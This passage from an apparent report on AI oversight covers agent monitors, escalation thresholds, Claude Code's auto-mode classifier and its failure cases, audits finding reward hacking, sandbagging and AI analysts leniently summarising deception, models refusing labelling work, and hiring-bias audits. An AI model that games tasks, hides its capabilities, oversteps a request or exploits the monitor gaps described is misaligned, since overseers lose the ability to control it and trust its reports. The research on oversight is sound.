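In exchange, the company finds about 86 bad decisions instead of 95. The second monitor can't recover the five that the first one missed, because it never receives them. The first monitor should therefore lean toward flagging doubtful decisions. If it caught 99% of bad decisions and wrongly flagged 1% of good ones, the second would confirm about 89 bad decisions and 2,000 good ones. Whether three more catches are worth 1,800 more false alarms depends on how much harm each bad decision does.

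The 2% figure may be too low, because good decisions that the first monitor flags tend to look bad, and whatever makes them look bad may also mislead the second monitor. If the second monitor confirmed 30% of these mistaken flags, people would still have about 3,000 false alarms to check. The company should test the second monitor on cases that the first has flagged, because results on ordinary cases will probably overstate its accuracy.

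### When the monitor shares the agent's blind spots

A company may want to use the same model as both agent and monitor, since it is often the most capable one available. This can work for isolated errors because the monitor has different instructions and reads the finished transcript, which shows the consequences of early choices. A model that picked the wrong customer named Novak while handling a refund may well detect the mismatched email addresses when its task is to look for mistakes.

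The monitor is less likely to notice a bias that it shares with the agent. If the model treats halting English as a reason for doubt, it will probably do so as a monitor too, and accept the agent's request for more proof as reasonable. Suppose the agent makes 10,000 wrong decisions, 2,000 of them because of this bias. The monitor catches 95% of the ordinary errors but only 5% of the biased ones, and the shop corrects all 7,700 that it catches. Of the 2,300 errors that remain, 1,900 result from the bias, so its share of the errors has risen from 20% to 83%.

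A monitor from another developer should help, but only as far as its errors differ from the agent's. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure of this called chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The expected agreement is how often two models would give the same answer if their accuracy were unchanged but their errors were unrelated. Suppose two models each answer 90% of a set of four-option questions correctly. By chance, both would be right on 81% of the questions and would choose the same wrong option on another 0.3%, so the expected agreement is 81.3%. If they actually agree on 95%, their similarity is 0.73. A score of 0 means that they agree no more than their accuracy implies, and 1 means that they always agree. The full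 measure uses the probability that each model gives to every option, so it also detects when two models lean towards the same wrong answer without choosing it.

The researchers then had language models judge other models' written answers to questions with known correct answers. The judges gave higher scores to models that were more similar to themselves, even after the researchers controlled for those models' accuracy. A monitor may therefore be too lenient towards a similar agent from a different company. The study also found that more capable models tend to make more similar mistakes, which Kim and colleagues also found with their multiple-choice questions. If that continues, it will become harder to find a monitor that is both capable and different from the agent it monitors.

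Judging a short answer is much simpler than reading an agent's transcript, so the effect may differ in size when monitors read transcripts. The similarity score also doesn't separate shared blind spots from questions that are hard for every model.

OpenAI has responded to the risk by running several monitors on each transcript, including older models. An older model may well have different weaknesses, though it may also share training data with its successor. A small model distilled from the agent's own model would be cheaper to run but a worse monitor, since it could have inherited the trait it was meant to detect.

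### What it took to audit 1,300 transcripts

In the summer of 2026, three outside researchers, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, relied on AI to investigate a security incident involving OpenAI's agents. They carried out the investigation for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and spent six days at OpenAI's offices. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes their work.

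Many of the roughly 1,300 transcripts were millions of tokens long, where a token is a word or part of a word. *Humans can't fight AI with AI* (Albergotti, 2026) puts the total at roughly 10,000 novels. At eight hours per novel, a person reading six hours a day, 220 days a year, would need about 60 years to read them all.

The investigators therefore used agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which often directed large groups of other agents. The agents searched for patterns and picked out short passages for people to read. The work used about $400,000 of computing at API prices, which OpenAI provided free. That is about $300 per transcript, although the agents also examined more than 70,000 messages and files. OpenAI twice raised the agents' processing limit, from 40 million tokens a minute to 400 million.

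The analysts wrote well over a thousand pages. Much of the writing was hard to follow, and it often didn't highlight the most important findings, so the investigators again had more text than they could check. One analyst left a large amount of data out of a chart, and nobody noticed for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts.

The analysts also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were studying. One analyst summarised a plainly deceptive act without making the deception clear. When the investigators had a second analyst review the case, it suggested that the first might have been too harsh, partly because other agents had approved the act. Albergotti compares this to giving a bank robber the benefit of the doubt because the other robbers agreed to the plan. The second review, by the same model, did not correct the first one's leniency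 and may have added to it.

This resembles the favouritism that Goel and colleagues measured, but the investigation can't show that similarity between models caused it. All or nearly all the agents were OpenAI models, and about 5% ran on the same model as the analysts. The investigators did not compare these results with those of another company's model. A model might also adopt the viewpoint of any long text it reads, whoever wrote it. Hiding an agent's explanations from the monitor might reduce this effect, but it would remove evidence about why the agent acted.

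The investigators never saw an analyst lie to them, but they weren't confident they would have noticed. They thought a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the analysts' errors. But people could not have completed a similar investigation in the time available. Changing the analysts' instructions improved the results somewhat.

This kind of audit suits a serious incident better than routine oversight. Auditing all 10,095 alerts in the earlier example this way, at $300 each, would cost about $3 million.

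### How reliably AI audits AI

The METR investigators had no correct answers to score their analysts against. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) used transcripts that came with such answers. METR had earlier collected transcripts of agents doing test tasks, and people had labelled some of them for misbehaviour. Hall and Thompson gave the labelled transcripts to five models, from the small GPT-5 nano to GPT-6 Astra, and compared the models' judgements with the human labels.

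Researchers set the threshold so that each monitor would wrongly flag 5% of clean transcripts. At that threshold, the best monitors caught nearly all the *reward hacking*, in which an agent cheats to get a high score on its task. They caught about 80% of the *sandbagging*, in which an agent hides how capable it is. Most of the sandbagging was artificial, because the researchers had told a model to sabotage its task and then removed those instructions from its reasoning. A model that hid its abilities without instructions might leave different traces.

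Two newer models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, refused to label the transcripts at all. Hall and Thompson suspected that different wording would have avoided the refusals, but kept the original prompt so that they could compare their results with METR's. A company that relies on a monitor would have to check for refusals, because a transcript it refused to label would otherwise count as one without an alert.

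A 5% false-alarm rate is very high for routine monitoring. Over 10 million decisions, it would produce about 500,000 false alarms, 50 times as many as in the earlier example. Hall and Thompson conclude that these auditors don't seem suitable where a company must catch nearly every case, but that they are extremely useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is.

For that purpose, though, the share of flagged transcripts is a poor estimate by itself. If 1% of transcripts contain reward hacking, a monitor that catches all of it but has a 5% false-alarm rate will flag almost 6% of transcripts. Taking that figure at face value would overstate how common the problem is by a factor of nearly six.

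### Correcting the monitor's count

A random sample of human reviews can correct the estimate. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) set out the method in *Prediction-powered inference*. The monitor labels every case, with 1 for bad and 0 for good, and people label a random sample in the same way. Then:

estimated rate = monitor's rate on all cases + average of (human label − monitor label) in the sample

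Suppose the monitor flags 2.0% of all decisions. In the sample, people find that 3.0% of decisions are bad, but the monitor flags 1.8%. The monitor's rate is 1.2 percentage points too low in the sample, so the company adds 1.2 points to the overall rate and estimates that 3.2% of all decisions are bad.

The 3.0% that people found in the sample is probably slightly lower than the rate of bad decisions across all cases, because the monitor flagged a smaller share of the sample than of the whole. The method uses the monitor's labels on all the other cases to adjust for this.

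How much this helps depends on how often people and the monitor agree about individual cases. Suppose the sample contains 10,000 decisions. People label 300 as bad, the monitor flags 180, and 160 of these are the same decisions. They then disagree about 160 others: 140 that only the people considered bad and 20 that only the monitor flagged. With millions of decisions in total, the margin of error is approximately:

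1.96 × √(variance of the differences / n)

Combining the monitor with the human labels gives a margin of error of 0.25 percentage points either way, compared with 0.33 for the human labels alone. Without the monitor, people would have to review about 18,000 decisions to reach the same precision.

A bad monitor does not bias the estimate, but it can make it less precise. If the monitor had flagged 1.8% of decisions at random, the margin would be about 0.42 points, and the company would do better to ignore it. The company can also give a weak monitor less weight by multiplying both of its rates by the same number between 0 and 1.

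The correction works whether the monitor is too strict or too lenient, and nobody needs to know why it errs. But the sample must be random, and the same monitor must label both the sample and the remaining decisions. Like any estimate from a sample, the result gives the number of bad decisions without showing which ones they are. Of 10 million decisions, about 320,000 would be bad, but the monitor would flag only 200,000. Even if every alert were correct, at least 120,000 bad decisions would remain unidentified.

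A random sample will still probably miss very rare faults. When only 100 of 10 million decisions are bad, a sample of 10,000 has about a 10% chance of including one. The company would learn more by reviewing every alert and sampling the unflagged decisions separately. Suppose people confirm 95 of the 10,095 alerts and find nothing wrong in a random sample of 10,000 unflagged decisions. By the rule of three, the monitor could still have missed as many as about 3,000 bad decisions, although the true number in this example is five.

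The method also treats the human labels as correct. Suppose the clerks see the monitor's verdict before deciding and go along with it in half of the 160 cases where they would otherwise have disagreed. If that includes half of each kind of disagreement, they label 2.4% of the sample as bad instead of 3.0%, and the estimate falls from 3.2% to 2.6%. The monitor would appear more accurate only because the clerks had copied it, so the shop should hide the monitor's verdict until they have recorded their own.

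Hiding the verdict doesn't help with mistakes the clerks would make anyway. Suppose a further 1% of decisions are unfair requests for more proof from customers with halting English, and that both the clerks and the monitor pass them as reasonable. The true rate is then 4.2%, but the estimate is still 3.2%. Reviewing more cases would only narrow the margin of error around the wrong figure.

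## Deciding which cases go to a person

If people can review only a small share of an agent's actions, a company has to decide which ones. *Escalation* means passing a decision from an AI system to a person, or to a slower and more careful check.

As with any check, a review is worthwhile if the loss it prevents, on average, is greater than its cost. Let p be the probability that an action is wrong, L the loss if it is, r the share of errors that the reviewer catches and c the cost of a review. The company should escalate when:

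p × L × r > c, or equivalently p > c / (L × r)

If an error costs $10,000 (L) and a review costs $5 (c), a reviewer who catches half of all errors (r = 0.5) should see every action with more than a 0.1% chance of being wrong. If r is 0.136, the share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers refused, the threshold rises to 0.37%. A company with worse reviewers should send them fewer cases, because each review prevents less harm.

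The formula leaves out the cost of refusing good actions. If reviewers refuse 2% of good actions and each refusal costs $50, a review costs about $1 more on average, and the first threshold rises to 0.12%.

Some mistakes also do more harm than others. In *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026) studied a program that predicts whether the Columbia River is too warm for salmon. Their illustrative scenario assigns a penalty of 100 to missing a warm day, 3 to a false alarm and 1 to a review. If the reviewer is always right, a person should check a prediction of "safe" when it has more than a 1% chance of being wrong, but a prediction of "too warm" only when it has more than a 33% chance of being wrong.

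When there aren't enough reviewers for every case above the threshold, the company can review the cases with the highest expected saving, p × L × r − c, first. If the reviewer's answer replaces the program's, review improves accuracy only when the reviewer is right more often than the program on the escalated cases. In one of Yu and colleagues' tests, the reviewer had to be right about 93% of the time to improve accuracy.

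### From rejecting to deferring

The idea of a program that can decline to answer goes back to C. K. Chow, who worked on character recognition in the 1950s and described an optimal rule for declining in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example with two possible answers, where declining is a fifth as bad as making a mistake. The program should then answer only when one answer is more than 80% probable, and how far above 80% makes no difference. Chow's rule is the same as the escalation threshold with a perfect reviewer, with c / L equal to 0.2 in this example.

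Chow's rule is simple but hard to beat. Yu and colleagues compared it with a method that combined six signs of uncertainty. The combined method ranked predictions by their risk of error slightly better, but it cost 0.567 units a day, compared with 0.416 for Chow's rule. It had to estimate risks of around 1% from only 1,195 days of data, and it sent 44% of days to people instead of 31%. However, *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities are wrong.

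Chow's rule also doesn't depend on who decides the rejected cases. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) proposed *learning to defer*, in which training takes the person's strengths and weaknesses into account. In one hypothetical example, a program is poor at detecting melanomas without pigment, but the doctor it works with is even worse, so the program should decide these cases itself despite its uncertainty. Similarly, if the doctor is more biased against a group of patients than the program is, the program should send the doctor fewer of that group's cases. Madras and colleagues prove that the reject option is the special case in which the person does equally well on every case.

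Later work, including Mozannar and Sontag's *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020), developed better ways to train such systems. The ideal rule is to defer to the person whenever they are at least as likely as the model to be right.

The choice of cases can change how well the person does. *Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026) tested three deferral methods on chest X-rays, where the rarer of two diagnoses made up 3% of the training images. When the methods passed on a tenth of all images, they passed on 38% to 48% of those with the rarer diagnosis. In a second experiment, 226 people sorted galaxy images into smooth and not smooth. When 90% of the images were smooth, people labelled 62% of the smooth ones correctly, compared with 72% when half were smooth.

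People did worse on the common type, which is the opposite of the rare-target effect. Pesenti and colleagues suspect that people expected a more even mix and began to doubt their answers after a long run of identical ones. Their evidence for this is exploratory, but the drop in accuracy means a company can't measure r on ordinary cases and assume it holds for escalated ones.

### A threshold with a guarantee

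Language models can give a confidence score with each answer, but a company still has to decide how high a score is enough. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) sets the threshold using a few hundred cases that people have already judged. In the paper, models compared pairs of texts, such as two summaries of the same post, and predicted which one people would prefer.

Suppose the target is that people disagree with at most 10% of the judgements the system accepts. The calibration step starts with a very strict threshold and relaxes it gradually. At each threshold, it counts the disagreements among the cases above it and calculates how high the true rate could plausibly be:

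| Confidence threshold | Cases above it | Disagreements | Observed rate | 90% upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 300 | 20 | 6.7% | about 9% |
| 0.7 | 350 | 30 | 8.6% | about 11% |

The procedure stops at 0.8, because at 0.7 the true rate could be above 10%. Someone who looked only at the observed rates would have accepted 0.7. Jung and colleagues tested both approaches on summaries, using 500 labelled cases and 1,000 random divisions of the data. Their method met the 90% agreement target in 90.8% of runs, as intended, but left 44% of cases undecided. Relying on the observed rate with GPT-4 alone met the target in only 47.5% of runs.

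The number of cases a system can decide depends on the quality of its confidence scores, and the usual scores were too high. Jung and colleagues got better scores by giving the model examples of five people's preferences in turn, then averaging the five resulting probabilities. On one benchmark, this cut GPT-4's average calibration error from about 22 percentage points to under 10. They also saved money by starting with a cheap model and passing only the cases it was unsure about to stronger ones.

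Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) used a similar arrangement with newer models in *JEV-as-a-Judge*. JEV, a cheap model that returns only a verdict and probabilities, sent GPT-6 31% of 1,610 comparisons. The combination was 0.9 percentage points more accurate than GPT-6 alone, at 41% of the cost. On two new kinds of task, where JEV was much weaker than GPT-6, it had to send 74% of cases to GPT-6 for the combination to match GPT-6's accuracy.

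The guarantee assumes that the labelled cases and the later ones come from the same distribution. Jung and colleagues tested a mild violation by calibrating on texts from some AI models and testing on texts from others, and the method still met its targets in more than 90% of runs. A shop that calibrated its refund agent on domestic customers and then started selling abroad would change the distribution much more.

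Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee covers only the average over accepted cases. If 5% of the claims the shop's system accepts are in halting English and the agent gets every one of them wrong, the overall disagreement rate could still be below 10%. The guarantee is also about agreement with people, so it doesn't protect against a bias that the people who labelled the cases share.

### When more review makes things worse

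So far we have treated r as independent of how many cases a reviewer gets, but real reviewers tire. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms. The share of healthy scans they correctly cleared fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning.

An extra escalation then also makes the reviewer worse at the other cases, so past some point, escalating more cases lets more harm through. Suppose a reviewer's cases include eight dangerous actions a day, each of which would cost $10,000, and every additional case lowers r, the chance of catching each one, by 0.1 percentage points. Adding a case costs $5 for the review and another $80 in dangerous actions the reviewer now misses elsewhere (0.001 × 8 × $10,000). With r at about 0.5, the probability of danger at which a case is worth escalating rises from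 0.1% to 1.7%.

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated this with 125 actions by coding agents, deliberately weighted towards difficult cases. An AI guard gave each action a risk score, and every action above a threshold went to a simulated reviewer. The reviewer caught every dangerous action up to a capacity of C reviews. After that, the chance of catching one fell by two percentage points with each review, down to a minimum of 20%:

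r(n) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C))

| Reviewer's capacity | Best share of actions to escalate | Dangerous actions that pass at the best share | Dangerous actions that pass if all are escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 reviews | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 reviews | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 reviews | 72% | 22% | 39% |

When the reviewer had a capacity of 25 actions, the best policy still sent them 80. The guard was poor at telling dangerous actions from safe ones, so letting more through unreviewed would have done more harm than overloading the reviewer.

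Turan assumed the fatigue curve and did not fit it to data from real reviewers. Because the curve falls so steeply, it is not surprising that escalating everything is worse than stopping earlier. The simulation shows what would happen if reviewers tired in this way, but its percentages are of little use for predicting results at a real company. Turan also decided which actions to label dangerous, and used three AI personas instead of people to check whether others would agree. Their agreement was only moderate, at 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. One persona called 87 of the actions safe and another only 45.

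Other researchers have designed systems that adjust to reviewers' fatigue. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) describes one trained on simulated reviewers who improve during a short warm-up and then decline with each case. Mou and colleagues' system tracks how often the reviewer has recently been right. In an image-labelling test with accuracy curves from three real annotators, it was 0.9 to 3.3 percentage points more accurate than a system that assumed constant performance. When it estimates that the reviewer is tired, it decides more cases itself, which reduces human oversight at a time when the model might also be wrong.

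### How Claude Code's auto mode decides

Auto mode sorts actions by the kind of harm they could do, as Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes. It doesn't calculate an expected loss for each action. Reading and searching files need no approval. Neither does editing files inside the project, because the developer can review and undo those changes. Most other actions, including shell commands and requests to outside services, go to the classifier. Users can exempt narrow types of command, but auto mode suspends broader exemptions, such as permission to run any Python program.

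The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The software removes the agent's own messages so the agent can't argue the classifier into allowing something. It also removes tool results, because they may contain hostile instructions from web pages or files. In Anthropic's tests, adding this material made the classifier worse at catching actions that went beyond the user's request.

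With the results removed, if a user says "cancel my job" and the agent cancels job 123, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked that number up or made it up. The same design would probably miss the shop's mistake with the two Novaks, because the classifier would receive the search for "A. Novak" and the payment that followed, but not the results showing two customers of that name. Anthropic has since given the classifier some specific facts, such as whether the destination for a piece of code is public or private.

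The check has two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second reasons through the case before deciding. In a test on 10,000 tool calls by Anthropic's employees, the first stage flagged 8.5% of harmless actions, and the two stages together blocked 0.4% of them. On 52 real actions in which Claude had overstepped, the full system missed 17%, though with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be between about 10% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) doesn't authorise overwriting the project's history.

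Some actions are off limits even if the user asks for them. According to Anthropic, the classifier is designed never to approve sending code or secrets to an untrusted outside destination. To do this, a user has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves. Organisations can add their own absolute rules, which makes sense for actions whose L is so large that no estimate of p is reliable enough.

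A blocked action first goes back to the agent with the reason, and the agent usually finds a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval, or ends the session if nobody is there to ask. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, an agent would take about 5,000 harmless actions to reach twenty mistaken blocks. Three mistaken blocks in a row would almost never happen if the mistakes were independent, so three in a row suggest that the agent keeps trying something dangerous or that the classifier keeps misjudging the same task.

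Cursor, which makes a code editor, has a similar system. *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, by Gomes and McPeak, reports that its classifier blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews and that users are interrupted at least once in about 7% of chats. Unlike Anthropic's classifier, Cursor's can open files, so it can read a program before deciding whether the agent may run it. The developers also gave it the same case repeatedly and took mixed results, such as allowing an action six times and blocking it four times, as a sign that its instructions were unclear.

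### Approving plans and answering questions

Reviewing a plan costs much less than reviewing every step. If each approval prompt costs $5 and reading the plan costs $20, prompts for every action in a 50-action task would cost $250. They would catch 13.6% of errors if the person did no better than Anthropic's testers. Reviewing the plan would catch 20% if 40% of errors were visible in it and the person caught half of those. It also lets the person correct a misunderstanding before the agent acts on it. But it can't catch errors made in carrying out the plan, so the company still needs a check on the few actions that could do serious damage.

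An agent can also stop and ask, as Claude Code does more often on complex tasks. A good question takes the person little time to answer. In one of Anthropic's incidents, a user asked an agent to clean up old branches, and it also tried to delete branches on the shared server. Asking "only the ones on your computer?" would have settled the matter. But an agent can only ask about an ambiguity it notices, and in this case it didn't notice.

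### Errors that a model makes with confidence

Most of these methods rely on some sign that a decision is doubtful, but a shared bias often produces none. A model that has learned a bias against claims in halting English may refuse one with a probability of 99.9%. That figure reflects how consistently the model refuses such claims, not how likely the refusal is to be right.

The escalation formula then fails because p, the chance of error, is wrong. For an $89 refund with r = 0.5 and a review cost of 20 cents, the threshold is about 0.45%. A shop that treats the model's remaining 0.1% as its chance of error will not escalate the refusal. If 60% of such refusals are wrong, a review would save nearly $27 on average.

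In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how well different methods find errors of this kind. They asked models factual questions and, for each wrong answer, randomly sampled 15 more answers to the same question. They called an error self-consistent if all 15 meant the same as the original answer. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors than smaller models, but about the same number of self-consistent errors, or slightly more.

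One common method treats disagreement between a model's answers as a sign of error. Its score in one study was how often it rated a wrong answer as more suspicious than a right one, so guessing would score 50%. With Llama 3.1 8B on science questions, it scored 88% on errors that varied between answers and 46% on errors the model repeated consistently. A program trained to detect errors from the model's activations did better, but its score also fell, from 92% to 79%. Checking whether several copies of an agent agree therefore reveals little about a bias they share.

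A different model can help. Adding a second model's activations raised that 79% to 87%. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5 14B made self-consistent errors. But Li and colleagues cite a study by Rao and Callison-Burch in which three other models repeated nearly all of JEV's most confident errors. The Qwen and Llama comparison concerns factual questions, while the JEV result concerns judgements of quality, which are closer to what a refund agent does. Stronger models aren't necessarily better at flagging their own errors. In Li and colleagues' tests of comparing texts, 12% to 21% of JEV's errors came with a confidence of at least 90%, compared with 25% to 41% of GPT-6's.

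Checking for unfamiliar cases doesn't solve the problem. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes between rejecting a case because it is ambiguous and rejecting it because it is unlike the training data. The software may classify a claim in halting English as neither if the model learned from thousands of similar claims, all treated with the same suspicion.

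Escalation, like a monitor that shares the agent's bias, can concentrate the remaining errors on one group. Suppose the shop's agent handles 100,000 claims. It is unsure about 5,000 and gets 1,500 of those wrong. It is confident about the other 95,000, but wrongly refuses 2,000 honest claims in halting English. If clerks decide those 5,000 uncertain cases perfectly, the error rate falls from 3.5% to 2%, and every remaining error affects a customer with halting English. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) calls this kind of result an "insidious failure mode", because average accuracy improves while the gap between groups grows. It found that declining uncertain cases can still work well if the model is already equally accurate for every group.

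### Keeping some review random

The clerks in this example would never see any of the 2,000 wrong refusals, so even careful review would not catch them. Lowering the threshold would not help much, since the agent is at least as confident about these refusals as about most of its correct decisions. If the shop also sends clerks a random 1% of the confident decisions, they will review 950 more cases, about 20 of them wrong refusals, which takes about 40 hours at two and a half minutes per case.

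Random review also keeps the threshold accurate. If the shop recalibrates using only escalated cases, it has no data on how often the agent is wrong when confident. Mou and colleagues point out that a system that rarely defers also can't detect when a tired reviewer has recovered, because it measures the reviewer's accuracy only on the cases it passes on. They suggest deferring occasionally to check.

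The shop should mix the random cases with the escalated ones and hide which are which. A clerk who knows that the agent was confident about a case has a reason to read it less carefully.

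## Auditing for a bias that no single decision shows

Each of the refund agent's requests for more proof can look reasonable by itself. Finding the agent's bias against customers with halting English requires an *audit*, a systematic examination of many decisions or test cases.

Auditors mostly use two kinds of comparison. In a *paired test*, they change only one attribute of a case and check whether the decision changes. In an *outcome comparison*, they look at how different groups fared in real decisions.

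### Paired tests

To test the refund agent, an auditor could take 1,000 claims in halting English, rewrite each in fluent English without changing the facts or photographs, and run both versions. Let b be the number of pairs in which the agent asks for more proof only in the halting version, and c the number in which it asks only in the fluent version. For n pairs:

difference in rates = (b − c) / n

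If b is 90 and c is 30, halting English raises the rate of requests by 6 percentage points. If language made no difference, the 120 pairs counted in b and c would split about evenly, and chance would almost never produce a split of 90 to 30.

Researchers tested human employers this way long before they tested language models. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2004 field experiment in which Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan asked whether "Emily and Greg" were more employable than "Lakisha and Jamal". Software is easier to test because a new copy can read the second version with no record of the first. The ten-model hiring study found its age bias with this method.

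It is hard to change only one thing in a paired test, though. If an auditor makes an applicant's graduation date 20 years earlier, the applicant gains either 20 years of experience or a long unexplained gap. A paired test also can't detect a bias that works through something the auditor left unchanged.

### Outcome comparisons

An outcome comparison starts with each group's selection rate, the share of its members who were selected. Then:

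impact ratio = group's selection rate / highest selection rate of any group

In an example from Gerchick and colleagues, 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance, so the women's impact ratio is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. Under the *four-fifths rule*, US federal agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. It is a rule of thumb, and courts don't use it to define discrimination.

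The rule is a poor guide when most people succeed. If the shop approves 98% of claims in fluent English and 90% of those in halting English, it refuses the second group five times as often, yet the impact ratio is 0.92, which passes easily.

### When the two tests disagree

Suppose two employers use models that consider whether an applicant has a recent software certificate:

| | Share with certificate | Interviewed, with certificate | Interviewed, without | Interviewed overall |
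|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employer A, younger | 60% | 50% | 10% | 34% |
| Employer A, older | 30% | 50% | 10% | 22% |
| Employer B, younger | 40% | 50% | 10% | 26% |
| Employer B, older | 60% | 40% | 5% | 26% |

At employer A, a paired test finds that changing an applicant's age has no effect, but the impact ratio for older applicants is 0.65 because fewer of them have the certificate. At employer B, the impact ratio is 1, but a paired test finds that the model lowers an older applicant's chances by 5 or 10 percentage points. The selection rates match only because employer B's older applicants are better qualified.

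Employer A's result is a bias only if the model gives the certificate more weight than the job warrants. US law on *disparate impact* covers practices that look neutral but put a protected group at a disadvantage. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026), a former chair of the federal agency that enforces this law, says that applying it to any screening device means checking whether the device measures what the job requires. Neither test shows this, so the auditor also needs evidence about how people with and without the certificate perform at work.

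### How many cases an audit needs

An auditor also has to rule out chance. To detect a difference between selection rates p₁ and p₂, each group needs about this many cases:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false finding to 5% when the groups' true rates are equal. The 0.84 gives the audit 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. All three of these differences have an impact ratio of 0.8:

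| Selection rates | Cases needed per group |
|---|---|
| 50% and 40% | about 385 |
| 10% and 8% | about 3,200 |
| 2% and 1.6% | about 17,300 |

Few small employers have 3,200 applicants from each group. With only 100 from each, an audit would have about an 8% chance of detecting a difference between selection rates of 10% and 8%. The four-fifths rule is also unreliable with so few applicants. Even if every applicant had a 10% chance of selection, one group's selection rate would fall below four-fifths of the other's by chance about 59% of the time. With 3,200 applicants per group, this would happen about 0.3% of the time.

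A small audit that finds no significant difference between groups is weak evidence of fairness. It only limits how large the difference could be, just as a sample with no faults only sets an upper limit on the fault rate under the rule of three. If an audit covers 100 applicants per group and finds a selection rate of 10% in both, the true gap could still be as large as about 8 percentage points in either direction.

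This is harder when a group is rare. An auditor comparing a small group with a much larger one needs fewer people from the small group than if the groups were equal in size, but still needs about 1,500 to tell a rate of 8% from one of 10%. If the small group makes up 2% of applicants, that requires about 74,000 applicants in total.

Combining attributes divides the data further. Two sexes and seven racial or ethnic categories make 14 groups, and adding two age bands and disability status makes 56. Each extra comparison also increases the risk of a false finding. If an auditor makes 20 independent comparisons at the 5% level and no bias exists, the chance of at least one false finding is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

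The auditor can correct for this by testing each comparison at the 0.25% level, but then needs about 6,100 cases per group instead of 3,200. The auditor may need fewer cases by using the first audit to find the most suspicious result, then checking that result on new data. An employer can also exploit the number of possible comparisons. Gerchick and colleagues warn of "discrimination-hacking", in which auditors choose the data or model that gives the most flattering result.

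Paired tests need fewer cases because both versions have the same qualifications. Suppose the decision changes in 4% of pairs, favouring the younger version in 3% and the older in 1%. An auditor can detect this difference of 2 percentage points with about 780 pairs, and can write pairs for any group, however rare.

### New York City's required audits

In July 2023, New York City became the first place in the world to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. The city's *Local Law 144 of 2021* requires employers that use such software to make or substantially assist hiring decisions to have an independent auditor examine it every year, publish a summary, and notify applicants. The audit reports selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of these, but not by age or disability. The law sets no minimum ratio.

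For software that scores applicants, the audit compares the share of each group that scores above the median. This can hide a difference among the top scores. Suppose two groups are the same size and half of each scores above the median, but an employer interviews only the top tenth of applicants, which includes 12% of one group and 8% of the other. The official ratio would be 1, but the ratio of interview rates would be 0.67.

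Wright and colleagues studied employers' compliance in *Null Compliance* (2024). In October and November 2023, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers for up to 30 minutes each. After checking the results and writing to employers, the researchers had 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Of the 267 employers that had openings in the city at the time, only 14 had published an audit.

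The other employers may not have broken the law, because it covers software only if the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Employers judge this for themselves, so two firms with the same software can have different duties. Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. Wright and colleagues call it "null compliance" when outsiders can't tell whether an employer has broken the law or is exempt.

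Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits were below 0.8. But auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many, if not most, tools on the market fall below that level, and that some clients paid for an audit and then didn't publish it. A low ratio can help a rejected applicant sue, so employers have good reason to keep it private. The published audits therefore probably understate the bias in these tools.

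Gerchick and colleagues later collected 116 audits published by November 2024, and 53% of them had at least one ratio below 0.8. An audit with dozens of ratios counts towards the 53% if just one is below 0.8, so this result is consistent with the earlier finding.

The same researchers found that 83% of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. Suppose, for example, that 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance, and another 50 applicants don't state their sex. If all 50 were women, the women's selection rate could be from 27% (40 of 150) to 60% (90 of 150), and their impact ratio from 0.53 to 1.2. Using this method, Gerchick and colleagues found that 70% of the ratios they could check might actually be below 0.8. The applicants with missing data are unlikely to all belong to one group. When the researchers assumed the same mix as among the other applicants, the figure fell to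 28%.

Some audits hardly tested the software. The law allows invented test data when there are too few real decisions, and at least one auditor produced the applicants' scores with a random number generator. Auditors may also leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data, an exclusion that mostly affected Indigenous applicants.

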